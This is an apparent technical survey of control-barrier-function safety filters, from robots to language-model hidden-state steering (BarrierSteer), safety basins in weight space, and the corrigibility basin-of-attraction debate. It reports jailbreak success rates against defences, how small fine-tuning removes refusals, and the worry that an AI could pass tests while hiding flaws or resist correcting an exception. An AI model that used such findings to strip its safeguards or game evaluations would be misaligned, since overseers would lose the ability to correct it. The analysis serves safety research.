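The proof behind a safety filter assumes that dh/dt ≥ -α(h) holds at every moment and at the machine's true state. A real computer calculates dh/dt from a model and a sensor reading, then sends a command that stays the same until the next update. The proof can fail in several places:

| Difference from the theorem | Step of the proof that fails | Repair |
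|---|---|---|
| The computer updates its command only at intervals | The inequality holds at the updates but not between them | Slack for the change in dh/dt over one interval |
| The command takes effect late | The inequality holds for an earlier state | Filter the predicted state, with a margin for prediction error |
| The controller knows only an estimate of the state | The inequality holds at the estimate | Require it at every state within the error bound |
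| The model leaves out some dynamics | ∇h · f + ∇h · g u is not the real dh/dt | Treat the difference as a disturbance |
| The disturbance exceeds its assumed bound | The margin is too small | A larger bound, or a guarantee stated as a probability |

### Commands that change only at intervals

Suppose the computer measures the state every T units of time and holds its command constant in between. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) point out in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* that meeting the barrier condition only at the updates does not guarantee safety. In the worked example with an input, dx/dt = -x + x^3 + u, let the limit be |x| ≤ 0.9, with h = 0.81 - x^2, α(h) = 10h and T = 0.2. At x = 0.8 the filter allows commands up to 1.35, so it passes an operator's command of 1 unchanged. By the next update the state has reached 0.96, which is beyond the limit.

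To find the slack that prevents this, let h0 be the value of h at an update and r the value of dh/dt just after it, with the new command in place. Suppose that dh/dt can fall by at most M before the next update. With α(h) = λh, require

r ≥ -λh0 + M.

Then dh/dt stays at or above -λh0 for the whole interval, so after a time t

h ≥ (1 - λt)h0.

This is nonnegative up to the next update if λT ≤ 1. The filter therefore needs a slack of M, and λ may be at most 1/T. (The example above had λT = 2.)

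Half the slack is enough if dh/dt falls no faster than M/T per unit of time, because it then takes the whole interval to fall by M. With r ≥ -λh0 + M/2, integrating gives

h ≥ (1 - λt)h0 + (Mt/2)(1 - t/T),

and neither term is negative before the next update. Apart from the sign of h, this is a theorem by Breeden and colleagues. They prove that its margin is at most half the size of one that keeps the ordinary barrier condition true at every moment, as earlier methods did.

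In the worked example with |u| ≤ 1, dh/dt falls by at most about 4.2 per unit of time while the state is in the safe set. For T = 0.2, this gives M = 0.84 and a slack of 0.42. With λ = 5, the filter now cuts the command of 1 at x = 0.8 to 0.56, and an operator who keeps pushing ends up at x = 0.85. Updating ten times as often raises that to 0.895. An oversized margin can make a task impossible. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, and their method, which uses smaller margins, completed tasks on which the earlier method failed.

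*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives by comparing the present value of h with its predicted value at the next update, with a buffer for what happens between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) instead allows small violations. It proves that a slightly larger set is forward invariant if the error from holding the command is small enough, which frequent updates can ensure.

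Backup CBFs need a similar change because they rely on a predicted manoeuvre. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) predicts it with the backup command held constant between updates, as the computer would send it.

### Delay

A delay makes the filter respond to a state that the machine has already left. Suppose the system in the worked example is at 0.8 under a command of 1, and a new command takes 0.1 units of time to arrive. With α(h) = 5h and no slack, the filter limits the command to 0.82. By the time this command takes effect, the state has reached 0.875, where the limit is only 0.33.

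If the delay is known, the computer can run the model forward, using the commands already on their way, and apply the filter to the state it predicts for when the new command arrives. The margin then only has to cover the prediction error. If the delay varies, the margin must also cover the states the machine could reach over the range of delays.

### Estimated states

An error in the measured state can shift the safe boundary by more than the error itself. In the worked example with α(h) = h, if the sensor always reads 0.05 too low, an operator can push the state to about 1.07, well past the 0.95 that the sensor error alone would explain. Beyond 0.577 the natural pull towards 0 weakens as x grows, so a correction computed from the low reading is too small for the true state.

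The fix is to require the condition to hold at every state within 0.05 of the sensor reading. In this example, the worst such state is the reading plus 0.05, and the true state then never passes 0.9. But if the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the operator can't move the state beyond 0.72.

With input limits, the filter must also be sure that a safe command will exist later. Backup CBFs ensure this by predicting a manoeuvre that ends in the backup set, but the prediction needs a starting state, and the controller has only an estimate. To solve this problem, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the predicted trajectory with a tube wide enough to contain the true one. If the estimate is off by at most e, the tube's radius after a time τ is

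e × e^(Lτ),

where the e in front is the error, and L bounds how fast nearby trajectories can separate under the same commands. The filter requires the whole tube to stay in the safe set and its end to lie in the backup set.

The backup controller must then keep the true state in the backup set, even though it also receives only estimates. Acting on an estimate has the same effect as acting on the true state with a disturbance added. This disturbance is at most the estimation error times the controller's Lipschitz constant times |g|. So a backup controller that tolerates disturbances of this size is sufficient, provided the estimation error has a known bound inside the backup set.

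Van Wijk and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a safe command within the input limits always exists, because the backup controller can supply one. The filter's optimisation problem may still have no solution, in which case the computer switches to the backup controller.

The tube can become too wide to be useful. For the worked example within |x| ≤ 0.9, L is 1.43, so an error of 0.05 grows to 0.21 after one unit of time and 0.87 after two. For systems like this, van Wijk and colleagues offer a second bound that accounts for the backup controller's feedback. It works best if the controller makes nearby trajectories converge.

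Their evidence comes from simulations. In one, a spacecraft must not rotate faster than 0.1 radians per second, and its gyroscopes have errors of up to 0.01. An ordinary backup filter that treated the estimate as the true state let the spacecraft exceed the limit, while the new filter kept it within the limit. This simulation assumes a bound on the estimation error without deriving it. Another simulation, of a mass moving along a line, omits a term from the theorem's inequality for simplicity. The theory also leaves out disturbances to the dynamics, so handling wind or an error in the assumed mass would require a further margin.

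### Dynamics that the model leaves out

Engineers tested a CBF filter without a robustness margin on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over if its motors stop. The filter had to keep the tilt within 15 degrees using at most 15 volts in either direction. The engineers found a safe set that respected this voltage limit by solving a Hamilton–Jacobi problem on a grid with 75 points for each of three state variables, then fitted a polynomial h to the result. The onboard computer solved the quadratic program in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

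When the engineers commanded a swing beyond 15 degrees, the filter kept the tilt within the limit. When someone kicked the machine, it stayed upright with the filter and fell without it. A plain CBF can recover from a kick because its condition also drives the state back from just outside the safe set, as long as the motors are strong enough. The experiment is weaker evidence about the theorem, because a polynomial fitted to a grid must be checked before we know that it satisfies the barrier condition.

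A humanoid robot has far too many state variables for such a grid. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, therefore use a very simple model for the filter:

dq/dt = v + d.

Here q lists the robot's position and joint angles, v is the commanded velocity, and d contains everything else, including errors in the robot's mass and the joints' failure to follow commands exactly. One controller proposes joint velocities for the task, the filter corrects them, and another controller calculates the motor torques that follow the corrected velocities while keeping the feet firmly on the ground. The filter requires

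∇h · v ≥ -αh + |∇h|^2/ε.

The last term is the ISSf margin from the earlier section on safety filters. If |d| ≤ D, it keeps h from falling below -εD^2/(4α). A smaller ε lowers this limit on the violation but keeps the robot farther from obstacles.

The hardware was TOCABI, a robot 1.8 metres tall with 33 joints, whose control loop runs 2,000 times a second. Its model gave a mass of 96 kg, while a scale showed 102 kg. In one experiment, a person wearing motion trackers guided the robot's hands to move paper cups past a box, and deliberately steered the right hand towards the box. With ε = 30, the person did this four times, and h stayed nonnegative each time. With ε = 50, h fell below zero in all three trials, and the shapes that represent the hand and the box overlapped by up to 8 cm. (The box measured 10 by 10 by 6 cm, and the filter modelled it as a sphere with a radius of 11.5 cm, so an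 overlap need not mean that the hand touched it.)

The theorem allows h to fall below zero by an amount that depends on D, so the violations at ε = 50 are consistent with it. But Lee and colleagues tuned ε manually instead of calculating it from a measured D. They therefore had no numerical bound in advance on how far the hand could enter the forbidden region, and they learned which setting was adequate only from the experiment.

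In another experiment, the robot stood on one leg while reaching with both arms, and the filter kept each hand within 62 cm of its shoulder. When Lee and colleagues removed the calculated torques and left only simple feedback at the joints, the robot fell. The filter's barrier functions cover joint limits, collisions and reach, but not balance, which depends on the torque controller. Lee and colleagues warn that uneven ground or unexpected friction could still make the robot fall.

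The filters were compared only in simulation, where the robot's links were 20% heavier than the controller assumed and both hands followed paths that would hit the torso. A plain CBF and an exponential CBF applied only in the torque controller each prevented only about half the collisions at every α tested. The ISSf filter with ε = 10 prevented all collisions for α up to 30, but from 35 upwards the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned. Slow updates alone cannot explain this, since αT was only about 0.018, far below the limit of 1 derived above. A likelier cause is that the simulated joints could not follow such abrupt commands.

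### Choosing the disturbance bound

To set a worst-case margin, the designer has to choose a bound on the disturbance. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2021) obtains this bound from measurements, by comparing the robot's actual motion with the model's prediction and enclosing the differences in a box. Since dh/dt depends linearly on the disturbance, its smallest value over the box occurs at a corner, so the filter only has to check the corners.

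One test used the Robotarium, a set of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech that researchers elsewhere can program remotely. The laboratory routinely uses CBF filters because many of the programs users send have no collision avoidance. The filters change the users' commands as little as possible to prevent collisions. Wheel slip and other faults can still cause a filter to fail if it assumes a perfect model.

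In the main experiment, seven robots started on a circle and repeatedly crossed to the opposite side, meeting near the centre. Each version of the filter ran for 30 minutes:

| Filter | Crossings completed | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBF | 82 | Repeated, the first after 5 crossings |
| CBF with measured disturbances | 42 | None |

A violation occurred when two of the 12 cm circles representing the robots overlapped. Emam and colleagues attribute the violations to network latency, model errors and wheel slip. The robust filter completed about half as many crossings, partly because it was more cautious and partly because three crossings took unusually long, probably due to latency. With 16 inequalities for each pair of robots, it still ran 220 times a second on average. If the crossings were independent, we could be 95% confident after 42 crossings without a violation that the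 risk per crossing is below about 7%.

The bound came from a Gaussian process fitted to earlier data and extends two standard deviations on either side of the mean, which covers 95.5% of cases if the error is normally distributed. Each robot's model has three uncertain quantities, and if their errors were independent, all three would lie within their bounds only 87% of the time. Emam and colleagues therefore call the guarantee probabilistic. They also suggest drawing a box around more than 99% of the measurements, but at 220 updates a second, 1% outside the box would mean about two exceptions every second. Most would do no harm, because the robots are usually far apart or the error points away from a collision.

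The form of the disturbance matters as well as its size. Emam and colleagues found that the errors grew with the command, so they model the motion as

dx/dt = (g(x) + D)u,

where D is now an uncertain matrix. In this model a robot with a command of zero stands still, whatever D is. A real robot that has not yet received the command to stop keeps moving, and no choice of D covers that. The absence of violations suggests that the filter's caution left enough room for latency in this run, but the theorem does not say that it always will.

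In a separate experiment, Emam and colleagues had the robots estimate the disturbance while driving. They reduced the robots' commands by 20% in one quarter of the arena to imitate difficult ground. The filter began with a wide disturbance bound, and the robots drove to the places where the Gaussian process was most uncertain and updated it after every 50 measurements. The estimated ranges came to include the artificial disturbance, and there were no violations. The method assumes that the disturbance at a given place does not change with time, so old measurements would become misleading if a motor wore out.

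## Can barrier functions keep a language model's output safe?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and the list at a given layer is the hidden state. The hidden state depends on the prompt and everything written so far, so it can serve as the state x. *DNAlign* (2026) describes generation as a discrete-time system in which the model's transition rule produces the next state and a safety method can add a control signal.

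A barrier function h also needs a safe set. For a car, h can be a formula in distance and speed. Nobody has such a formula for harmful text, so researchers train a classifier on safe and unsafe responses and use its score as h.

### How BarrierSteer works

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, a method that edits the model's hidden state at layer 20 while the model writes, without changing its weights. They used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set, for training and kept another 80 for evaluation. They collected each model's responses under nine known attack methods, and an automatic classifier labelled every response safe or unsafe. Each token's hidden state received the label of the whole response. This gave about 2.75 million labelled states per model, but the labels are coarse because the harmless opening words of an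 unsafe response also count as unsafe.

Four small networks, h1 to h4, learn from these states. The loss adds up

- max(0, -h_k(x)) over all four networks, for each safe state x,
- max(0, min_k h_k(x) + ε), times a weight, for each unsafe state x.

The loss is zero for a safe state if all four functions are nonnegative there, and for an unsafe state if at least one function is -ε or lower. The learned safe set is therefore the region where all four functions are nonnegative.

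For the dynamics, Tran and colleagues simply assume dx/dt = u. If x_{t-1} and x_t are the hidden states for two successive tokens, the model's own motion is v = x_t - x_{t-1}, which takes the place of the controller's command in a safety filter. When some h_k(x_t) is negative, the method solves

minimise |u - v|^2 subject to ∇h_k(x_t) · u ≥ -αh_k(x_t) for every k,

and replaces x_t with x_{t-1} + u. With a single constraint that v violates, the solution is

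u = v - ((∇h · v + αh) / |∇h|^2) ∇h.

The correction points along the gradient of h, so its direction and size depend on the current state. Suppose the state is a single number x, with h = x and α = 0.1, and the next token would move the state from 0.5 to -1. The constraint is then u ≥ 0.1, so the state moves to 0.6 instead. The filter cancels the whole fall in h and raises h by 0.1. With α = 0, it would still cancel the fall.

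To avoid solving a program with several constraints, BarrierSteer merges them into one function:

B(x) = -(1/κ) ln(e^(-κh1(x)) + ... + e^(-κhK(x))).

B never exceeds the smallest h_k, so if B ≥ 0, every h_k is nonnegative. B can be lower than the smallest h_k by up to ln(K)/κ, which is only 0.014 for four constraints and κ = 100. The formula for one constraint then applies to B.

### Attack success, utility and speed

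Tran and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all much smaller than today's leading models. The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that produce a harmful response. The ordinary rates in the table are averages over the nine attack methods on the 80 held-out requests. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, searches for weaknesses while the defence is running. SaP is an earlier steering method with linear constraints.

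| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The next table shows the side effects, with each score before and after adding BarrierSteer. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

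| Model | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Tran and colleagues describe utility as preserved, which is fair except for Qwen's mathematics score, which fell by almost half. (SaP caused the same drop.)

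The BarrierSteer paper also states that these results use α = 0.01, but its separate test of different strengths lists the same figures under α = 0.1 for every model except Qwen. The discrepancy matters most for Gemma, because at α = 0.01 the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. Six of the seven strengths tested gave rates between 64% and 73%, and the 53% in the table had a standard deviation of 23 points between runs, so there is little evidence that BarrierSteer protects Gemma against an adaptive attack.

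A larger α can give more protection, and can also make the model less useful. On Qwen, α = 1 cut adaptive attack success to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests and its MMLU score fell to 37.8.

With the merged formula, BarrierSteer takes 2.4 milliseconds to correct a token, compared with 34 for the full quadratic program and 191 for SaP. Since only some tokens need correcting, the relative difference over a whole run is smaller. One set of responses took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

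### Linear constraints and merged barriers

SaP also learns a safe set from labelled hidden states, but the set's boundary consists of 30 flat faces in a transformed version of the hidden state. When a state falls outside the set, SaP uses gradient descent to search for a nearby state inside, which makes it slow. A flat boundary is easy to learn and has the same gradient everywhere, but it cannot match a curved boundary between safe and unsafe states.

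To test whether curvature matters, Tran and colleagues trained a separate barrier on Qwen for each of 14 categories of harm, then merged them. Nonlinear barriers reduced the rate of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while linear ones reduced it to 2.9%. When only one category's barrier was used at a time, the rate across all categories averaged 4.7%, so the barriers also work outside the category they were trained on.

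The merged result depends heavily on κ, which was 0.01 in this experiment. With 14 constraints, ln(K)/κ is about 264, so B is negative unless the h_k average at least 264. Nothing in the training loss pushes them that high. Once a correction starts, the filter may therefore apply a very large push even if only one constraint is slightly violated. The size of this push could partly explain the low rate of harm. Tran and colleagues report no utility scores for the experiment, but in a test on Gemma with four constraints, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71.0 to 44.3.

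### Barriers on text and on prefixes

An earlier method by Miyaoka and Inoue uses a CBF to constrain next-token probabilities, according to *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). Its barrier comes from a text classifier. Tran and colleagues object that the method is slow because it requires constrained optimisation during generation.

Working on text has a theoretical advantage, however, because the dynamics are known exactly: the next state is the present text plus one token. One can require

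h(next text) ≥ (1 - α) h(present text), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

and exclude every token that fails. If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative for as long as some token passes. The cost is that the classifier has to score many candidate texts at every step. It may also misjudge them, as a hidden-state classifier may.

Another approach puts one extra token in front of the prompt and steers that token. The overview *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a theorem that, under mild conditions, a toxicity classifier defines a CBF for such a system for almost every choice of the model's weights. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar result and explains that the exceptional weights may differ from state to state, so one still has to check a particular model over the whole region where it operates.

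In their idealised transformer, depth takes the place of time, and the hidden states flow continuously through the layers. The input acts on the first token while the classifier scores the last, so h has relative degree 2. An ordinary high-order CBF lets h come arbitrarily close to zero. To keep it above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use the function

V = ln(h / (h - ε)),

which goes to infinity as h falls to ε. They choose the input so that V decays towards its value at some target level of h above ε. They prove that h then never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The proof requires a suitable initial rate of change, an unlimited input, and a state that stays where the input has some effect on h.

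The margin also allows for an imperfect classifier. The filter needs derivatives, so a classifier that isn't differentiable needs a smooth approximation. If the approximation's score is always within η of the original's, a margin of ε on the approximation leaves a margin of at least ε - η on the original.

Singh and colleagues simulated a model with two tokens, each moving on a circle. In 150 runs, the median closest approach to h = 0 was 0.34 with their filter and 0.08 with an ordinary CBF. No run became unsafe, but two fell below the margin of 0.1 without any disturbance. They consider it plausible that this happened because the simulation updates the input in steps, while the theorem assumes continuous updates. They make no claim about deployed language models, which have separate layers and choose tokens at random.

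### What the BarrierSteer theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for B. They conclude that the learned safe set is locally forward invariant, and that a state outside it moves towards it, with the violation shrinking by a factor of e^(-α) per step. The CBF theorem needs more than this to guarantee safe text:

| What the guarantee needs | Status in BarrierSteer |
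|---|---|
| h is continuously differentiable | Met, since the networks and the merging formula are smooth |
| Some input satisfies the condition | Met where ∇B is not zero, since the program can write any numbers into the hidden state |
| The state follows dx/dt = u | Assumed over one step |
| The condition holds at every moment | Not met: the program checks once per token and acts only after a violation |
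| h ≥ 0 means that the text is safe | Assumed |

The connection to control theory is weakest in the assumed dynamics. A robot's next state starts from the corrected one, but a transformer's layer-20 state for a new token depends on earlier tokens only through the layers below, which the correction doesn't touch. The correction can therefore affect the next layer-20 state only by changing which token the model picks. Even when the filter has just moved one state into the safe set, the next can be far outside it.

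Tran and colleagues acknowledge that even a single correction may not end in the safe set. The gradient of B can change over the length of a step, just as dh/dt changes between a robot's updates, and BarrierSteer adds no margin to account for this.

The theorem's rate also cannot explain the results. At α = 0.001, a violation would take about 700 tokens to halve, yet at that setting the success rate of ordinary attacks on Qwen fell from 23.9% to 0.2%. More likely, the correction cancels the last step's fall in h regardless of α. The direction of the correction also matters. When Tran and colleagues used the same barriers on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, attacks still succeeded 12.5% to 18.2% of the time.

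The theorem covers the value of B at layer 20, not the finished text, so some attacks can succeed without contradicting it. The networks learned from a finite set of examples and may give a positive score to a state that leads to harm. The layers after the 20th can also turn a state that looks safe into unsafe text. Tran and colleagues say that they offer no worst-case guarantee. Nobody has verified the learned barriers over a region, which would be hard because the hidden state of even the smallest model has 1,536 numbers. The largest verified neural certificate in the earlier section was for a system with ten state variables.

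### Safety basins in weight space

Researchers also speak of basins in the space of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each point in this space is a whole model. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, start from the weights θ of a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They pick a random direction d, scale it so that in each layer it is as long as the weights themselves, and test the models

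θ + αd, for α between -0.5 and 0.5.

At α = 0.1, every layer's weights have moved by 10% of their length. Peng and colleagues sent 80 harmful requests to each of four models from the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna families, and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. In all four, the attack success rate stayed low near α = 0 and then rose almost in a single step, while scores on ordinary knowledge questions declined gradually. The researchers call the region of low attack success a safety basin.

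A safety basin is like a sublevel set of the attack success rate, but it need not be forward invariant, because further training moves the weights and can raise the rate. The word "basin" does not imply convergence here, since nothing pulls altered weights back to their original values.

Their VISAGE score averages 100 minus the attack success rate over the sampled models, usually along three random directions. As written, the formula leaves out models on which every attack succeeds, so the score reveals little about the safe region's width. A perfectly safe region with a sharp edge would score 100 whether it extended to α = 0.1 or to α = 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately. The score also depends on the instructions placed before each conversation. Removing them lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21.

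VISAGE measures only along sampled directions, and a few of these reveal little about a space with billions of dimensions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that a random unit direction in n dimensions has a squared projection of about d/n onto any fixed d-dimensional subspace. If safety depended on 1,000 directions out of 7 billion, a random step's projection onto them would be only about 0.04% of the step's length.

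Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, moves the model in a direction that depends on that data. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten harmful examples was enough to raise the success rate of attacks from almost zero to 90%. The model stayed safe when they mixed 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the samples by gradient size, which measures how strongly a sample affects the weight update.

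| Training samples | Qwen-2.5-7B, VISAGE | Qwen-2.5-7B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

The samples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, whereas the models normally give long ones. Training on these samples moved the models' behaviour back towards what it was before safety training. The only pull that Bach and colleagues report is therefore out of the safety basin. Training on the samples with the smallest gradients preserved safety best, but the models learned the new tasks slightly less well.

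A language model's safety can be repaired after fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a VISAGE score of 56.1 for a repaired Qwen model, compared with 21.1 after fine-tuning alone.

Springer and colleagues have a theory of why harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe even if it starts out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety. The gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move, and this can bend the path into those directions. If the bending has strength γ, the displacement along them grows at least in proportion to γt^2, where t is the training time. Safe behaviour declines with the square of the displacement, so the damage grows at least like t^4 early on, and doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16. The proof assumes that this bending occurs and, in its simplest form, that the original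 model was perfectly aligned. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) likewise relates the loss of refusals to how far the training path extends along the most sensitive directions. A model can therefore have a high VISAGE score and still lose its safety after a short move in the direction that fine-tuning takes.

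## Do arguments that AI values lie in a basin of attraction meet the theorems' conditions?

Nothing pulls a model's weights back into a safety basin once further training has moved them out. Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI's values are different if the AI is corrigible, meaning disposed to accept correction and help with it. They reason that a nearly corrigible AI would help people make it more corrigible, so small mistakes in its design would shrink over time.

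### The argument for a basin

The idea comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Corrigibility* (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If such an agent has learned a distorted version of what its overseer wants, its successors inherit the distortion. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may have only a rough approximation of these preferences, but it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

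The first agent therefore only has to be close enough to corrigible. Christiano thinks this is achievable, because an AI needs little knowledge of human values to predict that people don't want it to lie to them or ignore the off button. Accepting correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals would not be enough, since a slight difference in goals would then make the AI and the overseer adversaries. Christiano compares a series of AI systems, each building the next, to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would still take it out of the basin, and describes his argument as "still not quite right and not at all formal".

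*0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Harms doubts that corrigibility would emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's local preferences, but expects a similar pull towards corrigibility. Unlike nearly every other useful goal, corrigibility doesn't give an AI a reason to protect its goal from change, so an almost corrigible AI should assist its creators when they modify it.

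### Objections and replies

Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah, two other alignment researchers, disagreed about whether an AI would stay corrigible as it learned. Byrnes argued that an AI's goals may change as it learns and reflects, and that corrigibility does not solve this problem. Shah expected an agent's goals to become more stable as it becomes more intelligent. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent built on a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach the fully correct one.

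Byrnes replied that the order of events matters, because an AI might become dangerous before it learns to keep its goals stable. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret. An AI might always do what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. It would seem more than 99.9% corrigible, because the exception almost never comes up, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception.

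Wei Dai (2022) objects in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* that people may be wrong about their own values, or unwilling to hear arguments against them, and a corrigible AI and its overseer would then form an agent with distorted values. The pair can end up with the right values only if there is also a broad basin around human values. But if there is one, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start with errors and recover, so corrigibility loses its special advantage.

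One commenter suggested the basin may be thick in some directions and thin in others, so people could stay inside it by being careful. Dai doubted they would be careful enough, given how few researchers study the question. Another commenter asked whether the process has a single end point. People's opinions would shape the AI while the AI shaped the society that forms their opinions, so a series of reasonable-seeming steps could lead to several different outcomes, some of them bad.

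Jeremy Gillen raises an objection about testing in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake, although the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks and drag, which the builders fix. The ship may then pass every lake test but still break up in a storm. To prevent this, the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

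For an AI, the storm is the situation after it has run large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about its own motives. It might then discover a desire it never had a realistic chance to pursue before, or drop habits that had kept its behaviour acceptable. Training against each visible fault may remove the cause or only teach the AI to pass the test. Gillen concludes that this approach will almost certainly fail. Gillen bases this estimate on imagining flaws that tests would miss, and admits that this method could mislead in either direction.

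An obvious reply is to go through the change slowly, testing and retraining the AI all the way. Gillen expects this to help little, because an AI that surpasses human researchers could recognise the tests and pass them, and retraining could still hide a fault without fixing it. Commenters raised two further points:

- The AI might notice a problem as it begins to appear and report it. People often take years to abandon a religion, for example, and have doubts along the way. Gillen agreed that some changes would be gradual enough for this, but expected many to be fast or hard to notice even from the inside.
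- A more capable AI could do more of the correction itself. Gillen answered that the shortage is not of labour but of the ability to predict, from safe tests, what will happen in unsafe conditions.

### What a proof would need

Turning any of these arguments into a stability theorem would require specifying a state, a rule for updating it, a function that decreases at each update, and a bound on how far errors can push the state per update. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* comes closest to such a list. It requires that the AI be willing to revise how it ranks outcomes, that the revisions aim at human values, and that they make net progress without leaving the basin, which is what a theorem would have to prove.

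| Argument | State | Update rule | Function that falls | Bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The AI's preferences | The AI builds a successor | Distance from the overseer's preferences, argued informally | None |
| Harms | How corrigible the AI is | Its creators modify it | Distance from full corrigibility, argued informally | None |
| *Requirements* | How the AI ranks outcomes | The AI and people revise the ranking | Assumed | Assumed |
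| Gillen (against) | The AI's design, with its hidden flaws | Engineers fix the flaws they see | Visible flaws only | None |

The state needs a measure of distance, and the obvious choices give different results. Byrnes's frog-protecting AI is very close to corrigible if we measure how often it obeys, but not if we measure whether it accepts correction. Harms has since accepted much of Gillen's criticism and adds that a small improvement in corrigibility might require an entirely different architecture, which would be a large step in the space of designs. Dai's objection implies that the state must include the overseer, and Byrnes's objection implies that the update rule must include the AI's own learning.

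Gillen's objection corresponds to a precise gap in a Lyapunov proof. Suppose an AI has a visible error v and a hidden error h, both starting at 1, and each round of testing halves v and leaves h unchanged. After ten rounds, v is about 0.001 and the function V = v^2 has fallen every time, but h is still 1. V is zero whenever v is zero, even if h is large, so it is not positive definite and Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply. We can conclude only that the AI approaches the set of designs that pass the tests. If each fix also hides part of the problem and adds 0.05 to h, the hidden error grows to 1.5 over the same ten rounds while the test results keep improving.

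The earlier example dx/dt = -ax + x^3 illustrates the case for slow testing. If a drops suddenly from 1 to 0.25, a state at 0.7 ends up outside the basin. If the drop comes one unit of time later, the state has already fallen to 0.34 and returns to 0. Delay helps here because the error shrinks in the meantime, but it would not help with the hidden error h, which does not change while the developers wait.

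The lack of a theorem refutes neither side. An equilibrium can attract nearby states even if nobody has found a Lyapunov function for it, and Christiano's argument could be right about the AI systems people actually build. Gillen's conclusion is also unproven. Proving it would require showing that typical hidden flaws grow, or that the expected change of circumstances exceeds what the basin can withstand. Applying the earlier theorem on disturbances would require measuring both the pull towards corrigibility and the size of the errors.

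### A model in which alignment cannot leave its range

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, do write down a state and an update rule. Their variable τ measures alignment from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and changes at the rate

dτ/dt = (1 - τ)T - τηG.

T is the share of human time spent on steering and checking AI. G is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify, or zero if the difference is negative. The constant η describes how strongly G causes drift.

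They prove that the interval from 0 to 1 is forward invariant. At τ = 0 the rate is T, which is never negative, and at τ = 1 it is -ηG, which is never positive, so Nagumo's condition holds at both ends. Invariance guarantees only that τ remains a meaningful fraction. If people stop checking, T is zero and the interval is still invariant, but τ decays towards 0 in proportion to e^(-ηGt). With ηG = 0.4, it falls from 0.9 to 0.12 in five units of time.

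For constant T and G, alignment converges to

τ* = T / (T + ηG).

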